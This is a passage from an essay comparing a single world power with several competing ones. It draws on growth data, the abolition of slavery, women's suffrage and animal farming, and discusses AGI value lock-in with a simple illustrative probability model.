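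Bet On It's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, citing Almeida and Ferreira, reports that the variance of economic growth is 4.5 times as high in dictatorships as in democracies. Suppose growth follows a bell curve with an average of 2 percent a year under both kinds of government, and the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points for democracies. It would then be about 3.2 points for dictatorships. The chance of the economy shrinking by more than 2 percent a year would be about 0.4 percent in a democracy and 10 percent in a dictatorship. Under each kind of government, growth above 6 percent a year would be as likely as a contraction of more than 2 percent.

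Knutsen's *Playing the long game* argues that constraints on democratic leaders stop them from adopting policies that benefit themselves and hurt everyone else. According to Knutsen, more than 200 years of data show that democracies typically grow more steadily and avoid the economic disasters common in autocracies. But Tsebelis's theory of veto players implies that these constraints may also block useful reforms.

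The harder problem is predicting which autocracies will succeed. *Democracy versus dictatorship?* says this research hasn't explained why some grew rapidly while others collapsed. China experienced both collapse and rapid growth under the same party within 25 years.

Separate states spread the risk. If twelve equally large states had independent results with the same standard deviation, their average would have a standard deviation 29 percent as large (1/√12). Twelve states run by copies of one mind would lose much of this benefit.

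### Mortal rulers with foreign rivals

Mao was 65 when he rejected Peng's criticism, and people who had seen collective farming fail could not abandon it until he died seventeen years later. Under an artificial ruler that never died, they might have had to wait much longer.

Autocracies have probably also performed better than they would have in isolation, because they could borrow from other countries. A government that silences its own inventors can still buy machines from abroad, and a central planner can look up world prices. A singleton would have to discover everything itself, so the record of these autocracies may understate how badly a closed singleton would perform.

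But rivals can also cause errors. Mao wanted China to overtake Britain's steel production within fifteen years, and his government exported some of the grain it took from farmers to pay for industrial equipment. Meng and colleagues put those exports at only about 2 percent of total grain production in the late 1950s, so they can't have been the main cause of the famine. Still, Mao would have had less reason to industrialize so quickly if China had had no rivals.

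## What history shows about correcting moral errors

The officials who caused China's famine didn't want the harvest to fail, so once they accepted that it had, they had their own reasons to change course. A slave owner, however, gets what he wants from slavery, so he may understand exactly what it does to the people he owns and still see no reason to stop. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. A state could therefore be good at fixing failed policies but bad at giving up profitable wrongs, so we need separate evidence about how well states correct moral errors.

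The end of legal slavery is probably the best case to examine. Different people took the four steps of correction, often decades apart.

### Who first objected

For most of recorded history slavery was normal, though people often sensed that it needed an excuse. Aristotle claimed that some people were slaves by nature, and a long legal tradition called slavery contrary to nature but customary among nations. Brown thinks nobody would have written such defences unless somebody had questioned slavery. But he knows of no organized movement to abolish slavery itself before the eighteenth century. The world had many independent states all that time, so political division alone doesn't produce such a movement.

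The first community to object consistently to slavery was the Quakers, a Protestant group. Four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest in 1688. Many Quakers owned or traded slaves and didn't want to hear this, but they had no priesthood or fixed creed, so nobody could dismiss a dissenter as unorthodox. Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, spent years staging protests against slave owners among his fellow Quakers, most of whom found him exasperating. By the 1770s, Quakers were making opposition to slaveholding a condition of membership, a change that took almost ninety years even in a small church that tolerated dissent.

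Where these Quakers lived also mattered. In most of the northern colonies, enslaved people made up 5 to 10 percent of the population, so Quakers there saw slavery often but didn't depend on it. Barbados had many Quakers too, but its whole economy depended on slave-grown sugar, and the few dissenters soon stopped speaking out. Twelve artificial powers might therefore criticize the use of short-lived workers more effectively if some of the powers used only a few such workers. If all twelve depended on them, criticism could die out as it did in Barbados, even if the powers differed in many other ways.

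Enslaved people knew slavery was wrong long before any Quaker did. They ran away, revolted and, when they could, published. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography, published in London in 1789, gave British readers a firsthand account of slavery. Yet Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the abolitionists took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. Nearly all abolitionists expected freed people to keep working much as before, and few considered them equals.

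### Two French colonies

In 1791, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the richest colony in the Americas, began a revolt that their owners couldn't put down. France was soon at war with Britain and Spain and needed the rebels on its side. Its officials in the colony freed them in 1793, and the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies the next year. The rebels had made slavery too difficult for France to defend, even though they hadn't persuaded their owners that it was wrong.

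Napoleon then reversed the policy. In 1802, his troops restored slavery in Guadeloupe, where it lasted until 1848. A much larger French army lost in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. The same government had freed people in both colonies and then tried to re-enslave them, and only those in the colony that became independent kept their freedom.

The comparison is imperfect, because Saint-Domingue had far more people and yellow fever killed thousands of French soldiers there. Independence was also expensive. In 1825, France sent warships and made Haiti agree to pay 150 million francs to compensate former colonists for their losses. Still, if a singleton freed enslaved workers and later decided to enslave them again, no independent society like Haiti would exist to resist it.

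### How Britain came to act

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery was immoral, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). But hardly anyone was prepared to do anything about it. Brown's research is mainly about this gap between disapproval and action, which he thinks people usually live with indefinitely.

*Moral Capital* (Brown, 2006) traces the change in British attitudes toward slavery to the American Revolution. When the colonists claimed natural rights, British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anybody, but the quarrel made slavery something people could be blamed for, rather than a fact of life, and made opposing it a sign of virtue. Until then, Brown says, everyone in the empire except the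 enslaved had benefited from keeping quiet. Rivalry thus produced useful criticism by accident, though the rivals began as factions within one empire.

In 1787, a mostly Quaker group founded a committee in London to end Britain's slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties, made the cause his life's work. Over the twenty years it took to win, the campaigners organized petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar, and circulated a diagram of a slave ship with 454 people packed into its hold.

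The abolitionists' chances depended largely on events that had nothing to do with slavery. After Prime Minister William Pitt died in 1806, several longtime opponents of the slave trade joined the new government. That government lasted about a year, and abolishing the trade was one of the few things its members agreed on. Later governments had closer ties to the slaveholders and mostly protected them until the Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise and changed the balance in Parliament.

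Kaufmann and Pape add that the campaign's core supporters never came close to a majority. They were mainly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and about 6 percent by the mid-1830s. But the main parties were so evenly matched that this minority could sometimes decide which one governed. Many Dissenters cared less about universal human equality than about ridding England of sins they believed God would otherwise punish.

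A persistent minority can therefore succeed if governments keep changing. If each new government has a 10 percent chance of being sympathetic, a campaign that lasts through ten governments has a 65 percent chance of meeting at least one sympathetic one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Under a ruler who never leaves office, it may get only one chance. This part of the British story supports the case for removable rulers, which a single world republic could also have.

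### Ending the trade

Parliament abolished Britain's slave trade in 1807, and its act of 1833 began the emancipation of about 800,000 people in the colonies. It could impose both laws on colonies whose own assemblies would probably have refused. It paid the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing, and it made most of them keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that societies are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected helps to design and judge the new arrangements. Parliament didn't consult the people it was freeing, who then had to fight over the terms of their work.

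Other countries' slave trading was harder to stop. British ships had carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, but when Britain withdrew, foreign traders took over much of the business. The Royal Navy generally needed a treaty before it could search another country's ships, so slavers changed flags. Between 1811 and 1850, slavers still carried an average of 525,000 people per decade.

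Britain paid some governments to help end the slave trade and pressured others. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845, and fought a short war with Brazil in 1850. The trade ended in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80 percent of the reduction. Brown claims that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. That overlooks Haiti and the French decree of 1794, but Britain did have enormous influence on later abolitions. Treaties against the slave trade also mattered, and *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes them as one of the first international treaty regimes, with military force as a last resort.

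Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost Britain 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Patrols, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05 percent of national income, and compensation to slave owners for 0.09 percent. Most of the rest is lost trade and more expensive sugar. (The items they list add up to 1.95 percent, and match their total only without lost exports to West Africa.) The estimate partly depends on how well Britain's colonies would have done if they had gone on importing slaves, which nobody can know. But sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while it more than tripled in competing slave economies.

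A power that reforms alone in a divided world can expect this disadvantage. Britain could afford it because it was already so rich, and because it lost a fixed share of its income each year, which doesn't compound the way slower growth would.

Moral principle seems to have kept Britain's naval patrols against the slave trade going. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) discusses a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols, which found that moral opposition to the trade was the main reason for supporting them. But principle had limits when it came to sugar. Until 1846, import duties protected British sugar, grown by free workers, from cheaper slave-grown sugar, at a cost to consumers of at least £5 million a year. Parliament then equalized the duties but kept the patrols, which cost much less.

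Britain, which ended the Atlantic slave trade, had also been its largest participant. Brown notes that European governments later used the fight against slavery as an excuse to colonize Africa, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from Britain's campaign that liberals should use force sparingly. A singleton wouldn't have needed sixty years of treaties and patrols to end the trade. But if one had taken control of the world in 1780, the people running it would probably have been profiting from slavery.

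### Free states and slave states

The United States had both divided and central power. By 1804, every northern state had abolished slavery or passed a law to end it gradually. Critics of slavery could live and publish in these states. Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838, became a famous speaker in Massachusetts and published his life story in 1845. The book made him easier to recapture, so he left for Britain, where supporters raised the money to buy his freedom.

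The federal government, meanwhile, protected slavery. The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in Congress by counting three fifths of the people they enslaved, and it required free states to return fugitives. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 let federal officers order bystanders in free states to help catch people who had escaped. A liberal singleton would be acting in much the same way if it returned smuggled workers to their makers.

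In 1860, it was almost impossible for the United States to abolish slavery peacefully by constitutional amendment. Fifteen of the 33 states allowed slavery, and an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states. If all fifteen had refused, ratification would have required a Union of at least 60 states, and there are only 50 today. Eleven of the fifteen left the Union instead, which started a war that killed roughly 700,000 soldiers. The victorious government abolished slavery nationwide in 1865, freeing about four million people in all.

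Some abolitionists, including the newspaper editor William Lloyd Garrison, wanted the North to secede. Free states could then have stopped returning people who escaped slavery, but they would have had no authority to free anyone in the South. Force did little to change minds there. After federal troops withdrew in 1877, southern states took the vote away from most Black citizens and kept it from them until the 1960s.

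### Would slavery have ended anyway?

If industrial societies were bound to give up slavery, how they divided power may have affected only the timing. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, but that the idea of a link between abolition and wider economic change remained influential.

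MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition was not inevitable and that activists' choices mattered a great deal. He relies heavily on Brown, though Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the unusual circumstances after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses how individuals used them.

Logos' *What We Owe the Past* objects that MacAskill dismisses Eric Williams too quickly and treats morality as separate from capitalism. For example, MacAskill admires Benjamin Lay but leaves out Lay's hostility to the market. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill credits moral persuasion with what revolts, war and payments to slave owners achieved. That is a fair criticism of MacAskill's short account, but it doesn't mean abolition was inevitable, since revolts and wars can easily be lost.

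A better argument that abolition was inevitable is that it began in the same country as industrialization, at about the same time. Brown admits that historians haven't settled how the two are connected. But he doubts that machines or skilled work would have made slavery obsolete. Enslaved people worked as craftsmen and officials in the ancient world, and owners have wanted slaves for sex, household service and status. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. Asterisk's review of MacAskill's book suggests that without the early abolitionists, slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer.

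Brown says the question can't be proved either way. He thinks a movement is very unlikely to start, but much more likely to win once it exists. If he is right, a civilization needs many places where a movement could begin, and it needs to let that movement survive its early defeats.

### Votes for women

Britain expected other countries to follow its lead in abolishing the slave trade, but they mostly didn't. Women's suffrage spread more easily. Brown says the women's rights movement grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, which had given women arguments about equality and experience in organizing.

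New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, Australia gave it to most women in 1902, and Finland followed in 1906. In the United States, Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, and fifteen of the 48 states had granted full suffrage before a constitutional amendment extended it to the rest in 1920. Opponents had predicted ruined families and disorderly politics, but people could see that neither had happened in the places where women already voted.

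The order of events doesn't prove that women's suffrage spread by example, since the First World War and women's own organizing also mattered. But it was more likely to spread that way than the abolition of slavery was, because letting women vote didn't put a country at a disadvantage, whereas giving up slave-grown sugar lost it business to rivals.

Some governments ignored their neighbours' example for a long time anyway. Swiss men voted against women's suffrage in 1959 and accepted it nationally only in 1971. Men in the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept excluding women from cantonal votes until Switzerland's highest court overruled them in 1990. A central authority had to impose women's suffrage there, as it did in the American states that hadn't adopted it by 1920.

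### Victims who can't argue

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many of these animals live in severe confinement. People disagree about whether this is a moral error, but if animals' suffering matters even moderately, it is an enormous one. The practice continues in both democracies and dictatorships.

Jains and many Hindus and Buddhists have refused meat for more than two thousand years, so the alternative to eating it is already known, but their example has persuaded only a small part of the world. Much of the relevant evidence is also public. Brown says he eats meat even though he knows it is ethically indefensible, and he uses his own case to explain how eighteenth-century Britons could disapprove of slavery and keep buying sugar. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) studies abolition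 for lessons that opponents of animal farming could use.

The victims' own abilities differ greatly, though.

| | Can they argue their case? | Can they make mistreatment costly? |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people | Yes, when they could reach an audience | Yes, by revolting or escaping |
| Women without the vote | Yes | Yes, through organized protest |
| Farmed animals | No | Hardly |
| The short-lived workers | Only if their makers allow it | Only if their makers allow it |

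Victims who can't argue for themselves do sometimes get protection. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and two years later William Wilberforce, who had led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, helped found a society to prevent cruelty to animals. But such laws have mostly banned cruelty that few people profit from. Stricter rules for farms leave them competing with farms elsewhere that don't have to follow those rules. When Britain banned narrow stalls for pregnant pigs in 1999, shops could still sell pork from countries that allowed the stalls. A large market can reduce this problem by restricting what is sold there, as California did when it banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs wherever the farm was. The US Supreme Court upheld that ban in 2023.

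The workers could be even worse off than farmed animals. A hen can't make an argument, but a visitor who sees her limping or pulling out her feathers will understand that something is wrong. The workers' makers could remove every outward sign of distress. More powers would mean more possible advocates, but those advocates would have little evidence to present, and every power that used the workers would have a reason not to look for any. The workers would need advocates who had a legal right to inspect them and bring cases on their behalf, and who were paid by someone other than the workers' makers.

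Alternatives that require less sacrifice might do more than advocates to correct a moral error. Brown imagines that people with many other foods to choose from may one day find today's meat-eating hard to understand. A civilization that learned to do the workers' jobs with machines that certainly felt nothing could give up the workers and lose little, and might then find it much easier to admit that it had wronged them.

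## How starting values and permanence change the comparison

Slavery existed for thousands of years before anyone organized a movement to abolish it. Its opponents could keep trying because no slaveholding government lasted forever. But in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve their values for millions or even billions of years. If they are right, much more depends on which values a civilization starts with.

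### How values could last almost indefinitely

Human rulers die, and their successors often disagree with them. Rulers can leave written instructions, but as Assadi points out, writing always loses some of what its author meant. An artificial ruler could avoid these problems.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill recaps the argument that a power dominating the world could use AGI to make its constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it. It would design its artificial soldiers and police to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It would also store copies of the original AGI in several places. Because the working AGIs' goals may drift as they learn, the power would periodically reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could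 summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

Digital storage can be extremely reliable. The power could keep eleven copies of a file, compare them every year and restore the majority version. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of developing a particular fault in a year, six or more will develop it in the same year about once every two million billion years. This estimate assumes that faults are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who reaches all eleven copies and changes them within hours.

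Even with perfect storage, a mind restored from an archive may change as it learns about the present. The power could forbid any reasoning that might change the AGI's values, but then the AGI might be unable to answer the moral questions that new technology raises.

MacAskill describes other ways for values to last. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that designed its citizens to approve of it wouldn't need to watch them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, people who choose their children's values may end it, even in freer societies. Once a civilization has invented everything it ever will, no new technology can threaten those in power.

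A regime doesn't need all this from the start. If it is secure for 10 years, it can use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For the process to continue forever, the chance of failure must shrink at each stage. If the chance stayed at 10 percent, a regime would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, though those stages would last more than 10,000 years in total.

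### Whether anyone could dominate the world

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that one institution dominates the world. Goldstein and Salib object that none ever has, and that liberal institutions work against such dominance. They add in *Liberalism Forever* that the argument explicitly leaves aside how politics might produce or prevent such an institution. They therefore think that whether lock-in happens depends mainly on institutions rather than technology.

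The historical record is a good reason not to treat lock-in as the default, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Past rulers lost power partly through death, disloyal officials and poor information, limits that AGI might remove. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows that constant change in the past is compatible with permanence later, but it doesn't show that permanence is approaching.

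In *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point of his own argument that this century could shape the far future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an informed guess that lock-in this century is at least as likely as human extinction.

### A model with two states

A simple model shows how starting values and permanence affect the comparison. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

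Suppose a civilization's values are either good or bad. In each century, bad values have a chance *r* of being corrected and good values have a chance *d* of being corrupted. In the long run, corrections and corruptions balance, and the chance that its values are good is

L = r / (r + d)

If the chance is p₀ at the start, then after *t* centuries it is

pₜ = L + (p₀ − L)(1 − r − d)ᵗ

Suppose a single power's values change slowly, with *r* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.0001. Suppose the values of an order of several powers change faster in both directions, with *r* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.02, because critics help it correct bad values but competition and persuasion can also damage good ones.

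| Chance of good values after | One power, bad start | Several powers, bad start | One power, good start | Several powers, good start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 1 percent | 37 percent | 99.9 percent | 85 percent |
| 100 centuries | 9 percent | 71 percent | 99 percent | 71 percent |
| 1,000 centuries | 61 percent | 71 percent | 94 percent | 71 percent |
| 1,400 centuries | 71 percent | 71 percent | 93 percent | 71 percent |
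| The long run | 91 percent | 71 percent | 91 percent | 71 percent |

The single power is always ahead if both start with good values, but several powers are ahead for about the first 1,400 centuries if both start with bad values. The single power then takes the lead, but because of its earlier bad centuries, its total number of good centuries doesn't catch up, on average, until more than 4,000 centuries have passed.

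Nobody is likely to know how good the starting values are. Several powers stay ahead for about 1,110 centuries if the chance that the values are good is 25 percent, and for about 670 centuries if it is 50 percent. Above roughly 71 percent, the single power is ahead from the start. If Williams is right that nearly every past society had grave moral blind spots, the chance is probably well below 71 percent.

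Suppose that at the end of each century there is a 1 percent chance that the present values become permanent. A single power that starts with bad values then has a 9 percent chance of ending up with good ones, compared with 63 percent for several powers. If they start with good values, the chance is 99 percent for a single power and 75 percent for several. The single power's long-run advantage no longer helps it after a bad start, because its values usually become permanent before it corrects them.

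Lock-in may also apply only to bad values, since rulers with good values might leave room for correction. If bad values have the same 1 percent chance per century of becoming permanent and good values have none, every civilization in the model eventually gets locked into bad values. A civilization of several powers that starts with good values has a 50 percent chance of being locked into bad ones within about 280 centuries, compared with about 7,700 centuries for a single power.

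These results depend heavily on the invented rates. A liberal singleton that really protected its critics might have a correction rate of *r* = 0.05 and a corruption rate of *d* = 0.0001, and would never fall behind the several powers. Twelve states run by copies of one mind might have *r* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.02, which would leave them with good values only 5 percent of the time. The model is therefore better for working out what to ask about an arrangement than for ranking arrangements by the number of powers.

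### All the eggs in one basket

The model gives several powers a single set of values, but in reality some could have good values and others bad ones. Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. By itself, this is a reason to expect less extreme results from several powers, but not better ones.

Suppose every power has a 30 percent chance of having good values, independently of the others, whether it rules the whole civilization or a twelfth of it. On average, powers with good values will govern 30 percent of the civilization either way. With one power, that share is either all or nothing. With twelve, the chance that none has good values is about 1.4 percent (0.7¹²), but the chance that all of them do is about one in 1.9 million (0.3¹²).

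If twice as much flourishing is twice as good, spreading the risk in this way gains nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the view that goodness has an upper limit, so a fairly small flourishing society may already be close to the best possible. On that view, near certainty of one good region is far better than a 30 percent chance of twelve.

According to the paper, it is much less plausible that badness has a limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. One good region might then not make up for eleven in which workers suffer. But the twelve powers would cause no more suffering on average than one power, so someone who thinks badness has no limit still has a reason to prefer the twelve.

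Having several powers can also raise the average share of good ones if the good powers influence the rest. Suppose good powers keep their values, and each bad power has an even chance of reforming if at least one of the other eleven is good. The expected share of good powers then rises from 30 to about 64 percent. A civilization with only one power has no other power to influence it, so its chance of being good stays at 30 percent.

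Powers can also copy bad examples. If each good power also had an even chance of copying a bad neighbour, the expected share of good powers would be only 49 percent. A civilization that began with 70 percent good powers would fall to 51 percent. Contact between powers therefore helps reliably only if good examples are more persuasive than bad ones. Women's suffrage spread partly by example because it didn't put the countries that adopted it at a disadvantage. Giving up unpaid workers could put a power at a disadvantage, so others might be much less likely to copy it.

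### When division becomes permanent

According to *What is lock in*, Riedel once defined locked-in values as the stable values of an AGI singleton. But several powers can also become permanent, either by agreement or because they are too far apart to affect one another.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that two countries could have AGIs enforce a treaty between them indefinitely. Each country would have to verify that all the other's artificial soldiers and police were loyal to the treaty, which would require much better methods of inferring an AGI's goals from its internal workings. Both countries could gain because they would no longer waste resources on economic conflict or war.

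Suppose Builder and Carer signed such a treaty, which fixed each one's share of territory and barred them from interfering with each other. Carer could no longer overtake Builder or put pressure on it. If the treaty also banned foreign propaganda, Carer's arguments might never reach anyone in Builder's territory. The two powers would still have different values, but neither could correct the other.

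*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests reauthorization clauses for major treaties, especially those on space resources and the rights of digital beings. A treaty with such a clause lapses unless the parties renew it. Carer could refuse to renew unless Builder let inspectors visit its workers. But Builder could make demands too, and each renewal would bring a new risk of conflict.

Distance could divide a civilization without any treaty. A star system might be much easier to defend than to attack, even against a far stronger enemy. An attacker would have to hit specific targets from light-years away, while the defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage until attackers invented ways to overcome them. But if star systems were still easier to defend once there was nothing left to invent,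 that advantage could last indefinitely.

Whoever first acquired a star system could then keep it. MacAskill considers groups claiming systems as they reach them, buying them at auction or receiving them under some principled scheme. The groups' power or wealth at the time, or a mistake in the scheme, could shape the distribution forever. The race to claim systems might also start soon after AGI arrives, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every other galaxy they could reach, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

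The powers could still criticize one another across these distances, but very slowly. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a critic on one side might wait 200,000 years for a reply from the other. As the universe expands, messages between distant galaxies will eventually stop arriving. Bostrom observes that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A civilization divided like this spreads its risk across many powers, but if 30 percent of them start with good values, those powers can't help the rest.

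Goldstein and Salib give a reason for distant powers to stay in touch while they can. In response to the worry that parties who always want more resources will have nothing to trade once everything has an owner, they argue that one civilization could specialize in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both would get more out of what they own. This is a good answer about trade, but two powers can keep exchanging engine designs without discussing how either treats its workers.

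### Which arrangement can turn into the other

Until division becomes permanent, several powers can probably become one more easily than one can become several. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that civilization will eventually form a singleton. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations, and he expects this trend to continue. The powers might unite after a disaster, as governments founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars. Or one power might gain a decisive technological lead and prevent the others from catching up. Wider use of cryptography could make a singleton harder to form, at least one that relies on strong central control.

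A singleton can break up too. It might grant its regions independence or lose control of colonies it can't reach in time. It might also meet an alien civilization and no longer be the only power within reach. But because a singleton can stop internal challenges, it would usually have to agree to its own division. Rulers with mistaken values would have little reason to create critics who reject those values, so division would be least likely when the civilization most needed it.

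In the two-state model, the best plan after a bad start would be to begin with several powers and unite later. If the civilization stays divided for 50 centuries, its chance of having good values reaches about 70 percent. If it then unites, the chance after 1,000 centuries in total is 83 percent, compared with 71 percent if it had stayed divided and 61 percent if it had been united from the start.

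But the civilization would have to unite around values that were typical of its powers. One power might conquer the others because it was willing to exploit workers, and selection pressure might already have changed every power's values. If the victor had only a 40 percent chance of having good values and made them permanent at once, the civilization would have done better to stay divided. It would also need to know when its values were good enough to unite around, but people with bad values usually think their values are good.

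An example in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how much permanence can matter. In it, small groups of terrorists have become able to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1 percent chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would reduce moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, refusing the government is worth 99 on average and accepting it is worth 95. If the civilization could undo the damage after a tenth of its future had passed, accepting the government would instead be worth 99.5.

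If people need a world government to survive, they have good reason to make it temporary. They could have its powers expire every fifty years unless most of its regions voted to renew them. But if the government were secure for the first fifty years, it could use that time to make the next vote a formality, unless the regions had kept enough independent power to remove it.
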